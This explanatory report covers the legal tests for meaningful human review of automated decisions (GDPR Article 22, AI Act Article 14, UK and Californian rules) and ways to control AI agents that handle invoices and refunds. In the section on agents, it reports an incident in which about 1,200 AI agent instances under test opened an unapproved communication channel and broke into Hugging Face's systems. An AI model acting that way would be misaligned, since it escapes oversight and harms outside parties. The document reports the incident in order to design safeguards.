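A company may have a legal duty to involve a person in a decision even if it calculates that the review isn't worth the cost. Privacy rules in the European Union, the United Kingdom and California all limit automated decisions that are significant for the person they concern and in which no human takes a real part. A company that makes such decisions has extra duties, and in some cases may not make them this way at all.

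*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces legal limits on solely automated decisions to a French law of January 1978, which barred courts from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that assessed human behaviour. An EU directive generalised the rule in 1995. Since May 2018 it has been Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

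### Article 22 and the four decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have a legal effect on someone or affect them "similarly significantly". A legal effect is a change to a person's rights or contract, such as a company cancelling an agreement. The second category is harder to define, but the GDPR's preamble gives the examples of online recruitment without human intervention and the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

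In 2017 the EU's data protection authorities published guidelines that treat Article 22 as a prohibition, so a company must comply even if nobody complains. A company may automate a significant decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data about health. The authorities also wrote that human involvement must be meaningful, "not a token review", so a decision still falls under Article 22 if a clerk approves every score.

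The GDPR doesn't cover the packaging supplier's invoice, because it protects people and the supplier is a company. This would be true even if a wrongly blocked payment forced the supplier to close. But a freelance photographer who invoices the delivery company is a person, and blocking her payment for two months could well affect her significantly.

Refusing a customer's 30-euro refund is probably not significant. The refusal doesn't remove her contractual right to the money, and she can still pursue the claim. But the amount isn't a reliable guide, since one of the leading cases on automated decisions began when a mobile phone company refused someone a contract worth 10 euros a month. Whether Article 22 applies also depends on the effect on each person separately, so a rule that wrongly refuses 100,000 refunds might never trigger it.

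Suspending the courier is plainly significant. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros for very similar decisions. *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) calls this the second-largest penalty ever under European privacy law. Uber's software had temporarily blocked drivers it flagged for suspected fraud and had blocked others, some permanently, for low customer ratings. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, describes a "complete absence of human intervention" and notes that blocked drivers could no longer earn money through the platform. Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, said, "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human" (Xinhua, *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations*, 2026). Uber has stopped the practices but appealed against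 the fine, and no court has given a final ruling.

The job applicant's rejection is close to the GDPR's recruitment example. The recruiter takes a real part in choosing five people from the top 20, but nobody takes part in rejecting the other 380, so those decisions are solely automated. The company might claim the contract exception by arguing that it can't hire anyone without sifting applications first. In their guidelines, the authorities accept this argument for an employer with tens of thousands of applications and no practical way to sift them by hand. The argument looks weak for 400 applications, which a recruiter could read in 20 hours at three minutes each.

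### When the score is already the decision

Often one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, rates how likely people are to repay a loan. After a bank turned down a loan applicant, SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice disagreed, holding that a score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. Here, a low score had led banks to refuse a loan almost every time. The court was concerned that otherwise the agency would owe people no explanation and the bank might not know how the agency had produced the score.

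Suppose the vendor of the fraud model runs it on its own computers and sends the delivery company a score for each courier. If the delivery company suspends nearly everyone who scores above 0.9, the vendor may be making automated decisions about the couriers, with its own duties towards them. Having an analyst at the delivery company sign off each suspension wouldn't remove those duties. If the delivery company runs the model itself, the ruling changes less, because the same company already produces the score and suspends the courier.

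The court set no percentage for "strongly". How often a reviewer agrees with the software would be a poor measure by itself, since even a perfect reviewer approves nearly everything if the software is usually right. A regulator would learn more from what the reviewer did with the suspensions the software got wrong, how long she spent on them and which files she opened.

### What the company has to explain

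The case about the 10-euro phone contract concerned Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the credit agency that had assessed the customer. Under the GDPR, people are entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that this means the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data. Handing over a complicated formula wouldn't be enough, but explaining how far different data would have changed the result might be. A company also can't refuse simply because the details are a trade secret. It has to put that claim to a regulator or court, which weighs it against the person's right to know. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling three months later and gave a credit agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation.

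Telling the courier that his score was 0.93 would fail this test. The company could instead tell him that the model had counted 14 deliveries marked complete more than 300 metres from the address, and that with five or fewer he would have stayed below the threshold. He could then reply that his phone had kept losing its signal among tall buildings. A good explanation makes the right to contest a decision much more useful, because the courier knows which evidence to challenge.

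### What Article 14 of the AI Act adds

By contrast, the main duties in the EU's AI Act depend on what a system is for, whether or not a human makes the final decision. Recruitment is on its list of high-risk uses. So are systems that evaluate workers or help decide whether to end a working relationship, which probably includes the fraud model that suspends couriers. Matching invoices and refusing refunds are not on the list.

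Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text of the Act's rule on human oversight, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build in the necessary measures or specify measures for the customer to put in place. The people assigned to oversee the system must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for faults;
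- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Another article requires the company using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

This doesn't require a human to approve every rejection. The Act requires people to confirm each result only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for the police and border control. The delivery company could perhaps comply by having a recruiter who monitors its hiring model's results and can reverse any of them.

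Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Providers have to enable overseers to carry out the listed tasks "as appropriate and proportionate", and a company could meet much of the list with a good manual, a day of training and a stop button, even if nobody has ever used the button. The duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias is particularly weak, since training did not remove the bias in the studies that Green reviewed. Compliance with Article 14 should therefore not be treated as evidence that overseers catch errors.

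### The two halves of the Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus is a package of European Commission proposals to simplify the EU's digital laws. The part that amends the AI Act became law in July 2026. It postpones the duties for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules to 2 August 2028. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, attributes the postponement to late technical standards and to member states' slowness in setting up the bodies that check compliance.

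The delay could be much longer for some systems. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a system on the market before the new date has to meet the requirements only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. If the delivery company buys a hiring model in November 2027 and leaves it largely unchanged, Article 14 may not apply to the model for years. The company would still have to comply with Article 22 of the GDPR.

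The part of the package that would amend Article 22 is still a proposal. The Commission wants to replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of cases in which companies may make them, and to widen the contract exception. According to Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, a company could rely on the exception whether or not a human could have made the same decision. That would help the delivery company with its 380 rejections, because it would no longer matter that a recruiter could read 400 applications in 20 hours.

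EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that this would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. In November, Turki (2026), in *Digitaler Omnibus*, reported on a European Trade Union Institute study according to which the proposal would weaken workers' data rights. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early compromise text from the Council, which represents the member states, because the text appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. The Council announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that it had agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. It now has to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the existing Article 22 still applies in full as of December 2026.

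### The British test

Britain has already made a change of this kind. On 5 February 2026 it replaced its own version of Article 22 with rules that generally permit significant automated decisions if the company provides safeguards: information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the outcome. Decisions that use sensitive data remain more restricted. The new rules define a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The police have almost identical rules under the *Data Protection Act 2018*, but a police decision is significant only if its effect is adverse, while the rules for businesses also cover favourable decisions.

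Most of the detail comes from the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). Its draft guidance of 31 March 2026, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, uses "ADM" for automated decision-making and sets out five things the human should do or have:

- assess and review the decision at a point where this can actually affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
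- have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The list isn't exhaustive. The person should apply it to every decision they make about someone, and the company should keep a record of how the person was involved.

The junior fraud analyst would fail on at least three of these points, because she had only a summary, no relevant training and no final say. The draft is less specific about the time and protection that she also lacked. If the final version mentioned time explicitly, a company would find it harder to excuse an 18-second review, though one could already argue that nobody can "assess and review" a case that quickly.

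The ICO requires a human to act before the company applies the decision to the person affected. A team leader who samples last week's suspensions therefore doesn't change their legal status, even if the samples improve the model. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count either, so an operations manager who sets good limits in advance doesn't change the legal status of the suspensions. Spot checks aren't sufficient, because the decisions nobody checks have no human involvement. If an analyst with a veto checks only 40 of 100 suspensions before they take effect, the other 60 are solely automated.

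In one of the draft's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a human resources manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement. In another, a bank's software sets a customer's credit limit, and a human looks at the case only if the customer challenges it. This decision is solely automated, because an appeal is a safeguard for automated decisions and doesn't turn them into human ones. The company must also consider how far a decision relies on profiling, because in the ICO's view profiles are often too complex for reviewers to explain or challenge. Profiling is the automated evaluation of things such as someone's behaviour, reliability or movements, and the courier's fraud score is a clear example.

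The guidance also narrows what counts as a decision by the system. When a shop decides which payment cards to accept and its software rejects the others, a human has made the decision and the software only applies it. The same seems true of the packaging supplier's invoice, which the company pays if the amounts match. The distinction is less convincing when the decision affects someone's livelihood. A company could replace its fraud model with a rule, written by a person, that suspends every courier with ten distant deliveries, and an honest courier would lose just as much work. The ICO would probably reply that such a rule still evaluates personal information, but the draft leaves some room for argument.

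The ICO recognises that the same decision may affect some people significantly and others hardly at all. Unless a company can confidently separate the two groups, it should apply the safeguards to everyone. Losing thirty euros is a minor annoyance for most of the delivery company's customers but means a week's food for a few, and the company can't reliably tell which customers are which. If it operated in Manchester, it might be wise to give every refused customer an explanation and a way to reach a person, which would cost far less than having a clerk review each claim.

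None of this is final. On 13 November 2026, the Information Commission, which had taken over from the ICO at the end of September, still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming" in *AdTech 3.0* (2026). The Commission is also legally required to write a statutory code of practice, which is due to follow the guidance.

### The Californian test

California's privacy regulator finalised its rules on automated decision-making technology in July 2025, and businesses have to comply from 1 January 2027. The rules apply when a business uses such technology to replace or substantially replace human decision-making, which means using its output to make a decision without human involvement. For a human to count as involved, they must

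1. know how to interpret and use the output;
2. review and analyse the output, together with any other information relevant to the decision; and
3. have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

The second condition is the hardest for the delivery company's analyst to meet. If she reads only the fraud system's summary, she hasn't analysed the location trace, the photographs or the courier's account. Her review therefore wouldn't count, even if she had the final say and understood what a score of 0.93 meant.

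California also reduces the uncertainty about significance by listing the kinds of decision it covers: financial services, housing, education, health care, and employment or independent contracting. Hiring and suspension are both included. If the delivery company expanded to Los Angeles, its rules for couriers and applicants would have to comply, but its rules for invoices and refunds would not. This approach is easier to apply than the British one, but it does not protect a customer for whom 30 euros is a week's food.

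People affected by a covered decision are entitled to notice beforehand, to information about how the technology works and how the business used it, and in many cases to opt out. A business generally doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. Some hiring tools are also exempt from the opt-out if they work as intended and don't unlawfully discriminate.

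| Regime | When it applies | What the human must do | What the affected person gets | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision has a legal or similarly significant effect | Take a meaningful part, beyond a token review | No such decision unless an exception applies; usually human intervention, a say and a way to contest it if one does | In force, with changes under negotiation |
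| AI Act, Article 14 | An AI system has a high-risk use, whoever makes the final decision | Understand, monitor and interpret the system, and be able to override or stop it | Better oversight, but no personal remedy under this article | Applies to hiring systems from 2 December 2027 |
| United Kingdom | A significant decision has no meaningful human involvement | Meet the five draft criteria for each decision, before it takes effect | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention and a way to contest the decision | Law in force, guidance still in draft |
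| California | A listed type of decision has no human involvement | Interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information and have authority to change the decision | Notice, an explanation, and often an opt-out or a human appeal | Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027 |

### The reward for a token reviewer

All of these regimes except the AI Act release a company from duties once a human takes a real part in the decision. One objection is that this rewards the company for using the cheapest human review it can find. Suppose an analyst who costs 30 euros an hour handles 100 suspensions a day. Approving them all in half an hour costs 15 euros, while spending five minutes on each costs 250. If the 15-euro review is enough to exempt the company, the courier loses the right to contest a decision that a human has only signed.

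On paper, every regime excludes token human review in some way. The British regulator, the ICO, took this position well before the recent reforms. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes the ICO's advice that reviewers should actually check the system's recommendation and not "routinely" apply it. But it is hard to find out what a reviewer does. A suspended courier may see an analyst's name in an email and have no way of knowing that she spent 18 seconds on his case.

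Companies' own descriptions don't settle whether a human is meaningfully involved. In its draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), the ICO cites a survey in which only 1 per cent of British businesses, and 10 per cent of large ones, reported using automated decision-making in 2024. It notes that many organisations call their systems "decision support" instead, and infers that true automated decision-making is rare because many systems retain some human involvement. That inference seems generous, since the low figure could equally mean that companies overestimate what their reviewers do. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance and sets expectations* reports that the ICO often found no meaningful human involvement behind recruitment tools labelled "decision support".

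EU law judges human involvement by how the decision was made, whatever the company calls it. Under the SCHUFA ruling, a score can count as the decision even if somebody else signs the letter, and an Amsterdam appeal court has dismissed some of Uber's human reviews as little more than symbolic. Large fines also make it risky to save 235 euros a day by using a token reviewer. But enforcement is slow. The French drivers complained in 2020 about practices that began in 2018, and the fine came in 2026. Their case was also comparatively easy, since the Dutch authority found no human involvement. A company with an analyst, a signature and a training certificate would be harder to investigate.

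Britain asks companies to keep evidence of human involvement. If a company has to record how a human took part in each decision, a regulator can check the records and see that the analyst opened none of the location traces. A company could still produce impressive records by making her tick five boxes per case, so the useful records are the ones she doesn't fill in herself, such as how long she spent and which files she opened. California requires the reviewer to analyse relevant information besides the score, so a reviewer who has only the score doesn't count as human involvement.

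The British reform also gives companies less reason to add a token reviewer. When the law prohibits automated decisions, adding a human may be the only way for a company to keep using its software. If the law instead permits them with safeguards, adding a human saves the company only the cost of those safeguards, and an honest company can admit that software makes the decision and spend its money on appeals. California's exception for businesses that offer a human appeal has a similar effect. This is an advantage of the permissive approach, though couriers lose the protection of a general ban.

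The AI Act largely avoids the problem, because adding a human doesn't take a hiring system out of the high-risk category. The company has to arrange oversight anyway, so it gains nothing by pretending that the software only advises. The Act's weakness is that Article 14 requires the means of oversight but little proof that the oversight works.

The objection is harder to answer when reviewers are sincere. Suppose the analyst has the trace, the training, the authority and five minutes per case, and still catches only half of the wrongful suspensions. Her involvement is meaningful under the British and Californian tests, and probably under Article 22. An honest courier whom she fails to clear therefore loses rights he would have had if the software had decided alone, including the right under these rules to have a person look again. Because careful reviewers miss so many errors, it would make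 more sense for the right to an explanation and an appeal to depend on how much the software influenced the outcome. That would bring many more decisions within the rules, including some where the software contributes very little, so the law would need to specify how much influence is enough. The Court of Justice has already had to start answering that question for credit scores. Until legislators answer it more generally, a company can offer the courier an appeal even if the law doesn't require one.

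## Controlling low-stakes tasks

The legal tests for human involvement do not apply to most invoices and 30-euro refunds, so the delivery company may let software settle them without individual review. If it receives 10,000 invoices a month, reviewing each one would also cost more than it saves. But a company that claims to control decisions nobody reviews has to explain how. People could control them by setting limits in advance, unless control requires a person to be present for each decision.

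### The thermostat

Wood argues that limits set in advance can be enough for human control. He sets his office thermostat to 72°F (about 22°C), and it then adjusts the heating without further input from him. He still controls the temperature, because the thermostat carries out his intention and he knows what it will do.

Wood then supposes that the thermostat has sensors that estimate how warm he feels, and that he can change the setting only early in the morning. A colleague who falls ill in cold rooms is coming to a meeting. Wood wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room and the colleague suffers. The thermostat fails the tracking condition because it does not respond to a relevant moral reason. Wood replies that the thermostat was under his control all along, and that he neglected a duty by forgetting about his colleague.

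Wood writes mainly about weapons that nobody can guide or recall after launch. He borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people write the rules, and the "firing loop", in which a machine carries them out, and he thinks control requires people only in the policy loop. For example, a weapon might be able to tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. Soldiers can keep it away from building sites, send it at night, let it fire only when several sensors agree, and set it to switch off after an hour. Each limit rules out some possible errors, so the weapon's behaviour comes closer to what its user wanted. Wood calls such a weapon a "will-extending" system.

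A "will-offloading" system leads people to let it form their intentions for them. Wood's example is software that recommends targets to an analyst. Although a human approves every strike, Wood thinks the human controls nothing if the recommendation comes first and the analyst defers to it. He grants that good design and training can prevent this. His distinction challenges the usual ranking of human roles. A clerk who clicks "pay" whenever the software shows a green tick has offloaded her will, while a finance director who wrote the payment rules and knows where they fail may have extended hers, even if she never sees an invoice.

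The argument depends on users being competent and acting in good faith, and on systems that do not keep learning during use. The head of finance who misunderstood her forgery model would not have extended her will by putting an amount limit on it.

Wood's standard is also rather undemanding. He holds that someone who fires blindly into the air still controls the gun, only negligently. That is a good reason to hold the shooter responsible, but a company also wants control to keep wrong payments rare, and it can only find out whether its limits do that by checking the results.

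### Deciding at the time

The philosopher Asaro (2012) takes the opposite view in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*. He thinks every use of lethal force requires an informed and considered human decision about the lives at stake, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes than soldiers. He argues that the laws of war need interpreting in each situation, and that due process includes the right to question whether a rule suits the case. Besides being present, the person deciding must have time, training and information, and must be accountable.

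O'Connell, in *Banning Autonomous Killing*, is stricter about timing. She wants a human to decide "at or very near the time of the lethal impact", and argues that programming a computer months or years before it kills leaves no meaningful human involvement. MacIntosh restates her reason, which is that this is the last moment when anyone can reconsider. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven contrast her view with that of Mark Roorda, who thinks careful planning under NATO's targeting procedures can preserve control.

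Wood objects that a rule requiring direct control over each attack would also forbid anti-missile defences, which often have to work without a human. If control always had to be direct or immediate, even long-range artillery would be suspect. Both sides may be partly right about different things. Davidovic (2025) argues in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare* that people can control AI weapons in various ways, and that useful policy needs a careful classification of those ways.

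### How much of the dispute applies to invoices

Much of the case against Wood depends on machines killing people. Human Rights Watch objects that machines cannot understand the value of a human life and that they reduce their targets to data points. Matching an invoice amount to an order amount raises no such concern. The argument about the last moment is also weaker for a wrongly refused refund, because the company can still pay it next week. A payment to a forger does have a last moment, when the money leaves the bank, so the company has a reason to protect that step in particular.

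Asaro suggests that similar arguments might apply to automated eviction, foreclosure and denial of healthcare. His objection therefore covers decisions that override people's rights, in war or outside it. The courier's suspension is closer to those cases than the packaging supplier's invoice is.

Wood expects his argument to apply to other fields, with modifications, because control that is acceptable in war should be acceptable where less is at stake. But he says that responsible use requires narrow limits of time and place. His anti-tank weapon operates over known ground for an hour, after which its user has to reconsider. Payment software runs for years, while suppliers, prices and methods of fraud change. O'Connell's worry about distance in time therefore applies to invoices, even though her worry about killing does not. A limit that a finance director set three years ago may no longer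 reflect what anyone at the company wants. The company can rely on Wood's argument only if somebody keeps checking and renewing the limits.

### Eight controls

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) considers whether people could authorise a weapon's later actions through a contract they establish beforehand. The delivery company's equivalent could fit on a page. The amounts here are invented.

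| Control | Invoices | Refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Written purpose | Pay valid invoices on time | Repay customers for groceries that never came |
| Amount limits | 400 euros per invoice, 1,500 per supplier per week, 120,000 a day in total | Claims of up to 50 euros, and no more than 200 refusals a day |
| Excluded cases | New suppliers and changed bank details | Addresses where location data often fail |
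| Doubtful cases that go to a clerk | The amount differs from the order by more than 2 per cent | The photograph and the location data disagree |
| Undo period | Payments wait 24 hours before leaving the bank | Customers can object for 60 days, and the photograph stays on file for 90 |
| Log | The data, the rule and the limits in force for each payment | The same, plus the message to the customer |
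| Named owner | The head of accounts payable, with a deputy | The head of customer service, with a deputy |
| Stop switch | Halts every payment, and clerks pay urgent invoices by hand | Halts every refusal, and claims wait for a clerk |

The purpose comes first because people need it to judge the other controls. If the company had written the purpose as "reduce the cost of refunds", software that refused every claim would achieve it.

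A limit on each payment does little without a limit on the total, as shown by the purchasing agent that placed 40 overpriced orders. The cap on refusals similarly limits a total. If the software normally refuses 100 claims a day and suddenly refuses 200, a faulty rule is a more likely cause than a rise in dishonesty.

Exclusions cover problems that people can foresee, while the rule for doubtful cases covers conflicts that the software can detect when they arise. This rule must not pick out more invoices than the clerks have time to check. If it picks out 4 per cent of 10,000 monthly invoices and each takes five minutes, the clerks need about 33 hours a month. At 30 per cent they would need 250 hours, and would probably start approving invoices unread. Neither control helps when the software is wrong but doesn't flag the case as doubtful, as with the model that mistook scans for forgeries.

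An undo period is useful only if someone has a chance to notice a problem before it ends. The company could email the supplier, at an address it already had on file, to say that a payment will leave tomorrow and to which account. The real supplier would notice if the account number wasn't theirs.

Somebody at the delivery company should compare the log with bank statements and with suppliers' own records of what they received, because the log alone may not reveal fraud. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber-security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes an invented case in which an intruder approves payments through a company's purchasing agent. The log looks normal because every action carries the agent's trusted identity.

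### Checking 300 payments instead of 10,000

Each month, a team leader draws 300 automatic payments at random and checks them thoroughly. Suppose she finds no errors. If the true error rate were *p*, the chance of such a clean sample would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. At a rate of 1 per cent, this chance is just under 5 per cent, and at higher rates it is smaller still. She can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 1 per cent. The shortcut is to divide 3 by the size of the sample, and 3 divided by 300 is 1 per cent. (The 3 is there because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.)

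A sample of 300 would support nearly the same conclusion about 100,000 payments as about 10,000. Reviewing all 10,000 at 2 euros each would cost 20,000 euros a month, while checking 300 at 20 euros each would cost 6,000. The company should spend this larger amount on each sampled payment, because the calculation assumes that the team leader finds every error in the sample. If she finds half of them, a clean sample shows only that the true error rate is below about 2 per cent. With 20 euros per payment, she has time to ring the supplier and look at the warehouse records.

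Even with a true error rate of only 0.5 per cent, a sample of 300 will contain at least one error about 78 per cent of the time. One error in the sample is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.6 per cent, and two with up to about 2.1 per cent. The company should decide beforehand how many errors are too many, or it will be tempted to explain each one away. If it stops automatic payments whenever the sample contains four or more errors, software with an error rate of 0.5 per cent would trigger a stop about one month in 15, and software with a rate of 2 per cent in about 85 per cent of months.

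Complaints can't replace the random sample, because they come only from people who notice a mistake and report it. Suppose the software refuses 1,000 refunds, 50 of them wrongly, and one in five of those 50 customers complains. The company learns of ten mistakes and may conclude that its error rate is 1 per cent, when it is 5. A random sample of 300 refusals would contain about 15 mistakes, or 5 per cent. Complaints are an even worse guide to mistaken payments, because someone paid on a forged document won't report it.

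The company still needs complaints. Only the customer knows that the bag went to the wrong door, and a reviewer with a clear photograph of a doorstep may never suspect it. Complaints are also quicker, so if ten arrive from one street in an evening, the company should act on them without waiting for the end of the month.

Random sampling is bad at finding rare errors, which matters when they are expensive. For example, a small supplier might have to close because the software held back its valid invoice. If this happens once in 100,000 invoices and costs the supplier's owners and staff 400,000 euros, the average loss is 4 euros per invoice. Ordinary wrong payments, at a rate of 1 per cent and 200 euros each, cost an average of 2 euros per invoice. Yet a monthly sample of 300 invoices would miss the rarer error more than 99 times in 100. That error needs a separate check, such as a daily list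 of every overdue invoice from a supplier that depends on the company, which would be short enough for a clerk to read in full.

### Agents that do office work

A limit on payments covers only part of what an AI agent does. Companies can already buy agents for invoices. Braintree, a consultancy that helps companies install Microsoft's accounting software, says in its press release *Keeping the human in the finance loop* (2026) that Microsoft's new agents can automate supplier payments from end to end.

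PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that an agent with access to email, purchasing and payments can give one identity duties that decades of financial controls have kept separate. Traditionally, one employee orders the goods, another confirms delivery and a third pays, so a fraudster has to fool or bribe more than one person. If a single agent does all three, one deceptive email may be enough to trigger a fraudulent payment. The company can restore the separation by using several agents with different permissions.

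Singapore's guidance for companies, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), distinguishes an agent's action-space (what its tools and permissions let it do) from its autonomy (how far it chooses its own steps). The delivery company can allow a good deal of autonomy if the action-space is small. Its refund agent might read the records in any order but have no permission to pay more than 50 euros or delete a photograph. Withholding permission to delete photographs is a much stronger control than telling the agent not to delete them. Wood similarly points out that a weapon with a range of five miles can't hit a city fifty miles away.

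A stop switch is useless until somebody knows there is something to stop, as events at OpenAI in 2026 show. *When the machine should stop and call a human*, a commentary in *Fortune* (Bolling, 2026), recounts that about 1,200 instances of a system OpenAI was testing found an unapproved way to communicate. They then broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's security team took three days to realise that its own agents were responsible. Agents in a security test are looking for weaknesses, so the incident is a poor guide to how often a refund agent would misbehave.

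IMDA considers continuous human oversight of every agent impractical at scale, so it recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as irreversible actions or payments above a set amount. For the refund agent, the customer service manager could begin by approving a plan to read the message, order, photograph and policy, then pay or refuse the claim. The plan is almost the same for every claim, so she can approve it once, with care. This suits how people behave, since Claude Code's users rejected far more plans than single commands. Software outside the agent should then block any action that isn't in the plan.

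Within the plan, the system can read records, draft replies and add notes without approval, since anyone can undo these actions. Deleting a photograph needs a person's approval. A complaint logged against the courier can be withdrawn, but the fraud model may use it first, so it should stay out of the model's data until someone has confirmed it.

Messages can't be unsent, but requiring approval for every refusal would put the company back to reviewing each case. A wrong refusal is easy to correct, so a standard message that explains how to object can go out automatically. A person should approve anything the agent writes in its own words to a courier or supplier before it is sent. A step therefore needs approval when it can't be undone and a mistake would have serious consequences.

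*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes three companies that set similar limits when using Claude Code with Anthropic's automated check. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, let agents run overnight on tasks with a measurable score, but block the most dangerous commands outright, such as those that delete a folder and everything in it. At the software company Gusto, the check has blocked at least one action in about 10 per cent of one team's sessions since mid-May, and one engineer still verifies each step by hand when the agent works on live systems. Garner Health gave Claude Code to all 550 employees and connected it to its customer records. Its platform engineering manager configured his own Claude Code so that the automated check cannot approve emails or chat messages to other people.

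Anthropic published this account of its own product, and it covers mostly programming work and gives no figures for mistakes. It is still interesting that engineers at both Nuro and Garner Health chose to have a person approve communication with colleagues, even though the automated check could have done so.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners are more cautious. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad access. A refund agent handles small sums, but it also processes home addresses and photographs of people's front doors, so its task may be sensitive. Bolling reports that in September Spain's data protection authority disclosed what it calls the first personal-data breach carried out by an AI agent.

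### How control slips away

In the agencies' hypothetical case, a company gives its purchasing agent wide access to email, contracts and financial systems to reduce friction, and checks these permissions only at launch. Other agents come to rely on its output. When an intruder takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, the intruder can do whatever the agent can, and the company loses control of its payments without anyone having decided to give it up.

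A business can lose control when conditions change but its rules stay the same. For example, a large supplier might switch to a new invoice format, or forgers might stop using scanners. The software runs as before and nothing odd appears in the log. Staff can detect the change from a rising number of errors in the monthly sample, or from a shift in the mix of incoming cases, such as scans growing from 2 to 15 per cent of invoices. The mix gives earlier warning because a computer can count scans every day without anyone judging whether a payment was right.

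The temptation to raise a limit for convenience is harder to resist. A clerk goes on holiday, so the head of accounts payable raises the limit for automatic approval from 400 to 600 euros. Before Christmas she raises it to 1,000, and nobody lowers it in January. Each increase was reasonable, but the software now handles most of the money instead of a third. The company can spot this from a log that shows only increases, and from a fall in the share of spending that a person sees. Raising a limit is fine if the evidence supports it, so the log should show the latest sample result beside each change.

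If the head of accounts payable takes another job, she may remain the listed owner while alerts go to a mailbox that nobody reads. Nobody notices because the payments keep flowing. Signs of this problem are an alert that has gone unanswered for weeks, or a listed owner who cannot explain why the limit is 1,000 euros. The company can check for it by asking the owner, four times a year, to halt all payments for an hour while the clerks pay a few invoices by hand. The exercise also tests the stop switch and keeps the clerks in practice. IMDA notes that a loss of skill can threaten a company's ability to carry on when its agents fail.

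The clerks who handle doubtful cases can also become less careful over time. IMDA suggests monitoring how often people override an agent and how long they take to respond. If a clerk's average time per invoice falls from five minutes to 20 seconds, the clerk's approval is no longer a meaningful check.

Wood's weapon switches itself off after an hour. The company could do something similar with its payment software by letting the software's authority to pay expire every six months unless the named owner renews it, giving the latest sample result and a reason for each changed limit. Renewal might become a formality too, but it is easier to take care over two decisions a year than over 10,000 clicks a month. If the owner has left without a successor, the automatic payments will stop, and somebody will have to find out who is in charge.

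## Controlling high-stakes tasks

Checking a monthly sample of 300 payments works well for small invoices, but a wrongly suspended courier might lose weeks of income before anyone checked his case. Companies therefore tend to have a person review suspensions and job applications before the software's decision takes effect. Since 2023, courts, journalists and a regulator have examined several of these arrangements, and often the company could not show that the reviewer contributed much.

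### The risk team in Kraków

Uber's software used dozens of rules to look for fraud by drivers, such as cancelling many rides in a short time. When it flagged a driver, the case went to a risk team in Kraków. Two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*. Uber's protocols also told them to look beyond the software's information, as BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains. These requirements are stricter than most approval gates, and a lower court in Amsterdam accepted the process as "meaningful human intervention".

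Four drivers appealed. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding for three of them on 4 April 2023, in one of three linked judgments about Uber and its rival Ola Cabs. It ruled that Uber had not shown the review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act".

Uber had not explained how the two employees influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* quotes the court's complaint that Uber had not made clear "what the qualifications and level of knowledge of the employees in question are". Biber (2024) points out in *Between Humans and Machines* that the messages closing the accounts were very general and mentioned no specific conduct. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court also had no examples or figures for drivers whom the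 team had spoken to after a temporary block, before deciding whether to make it permanent.

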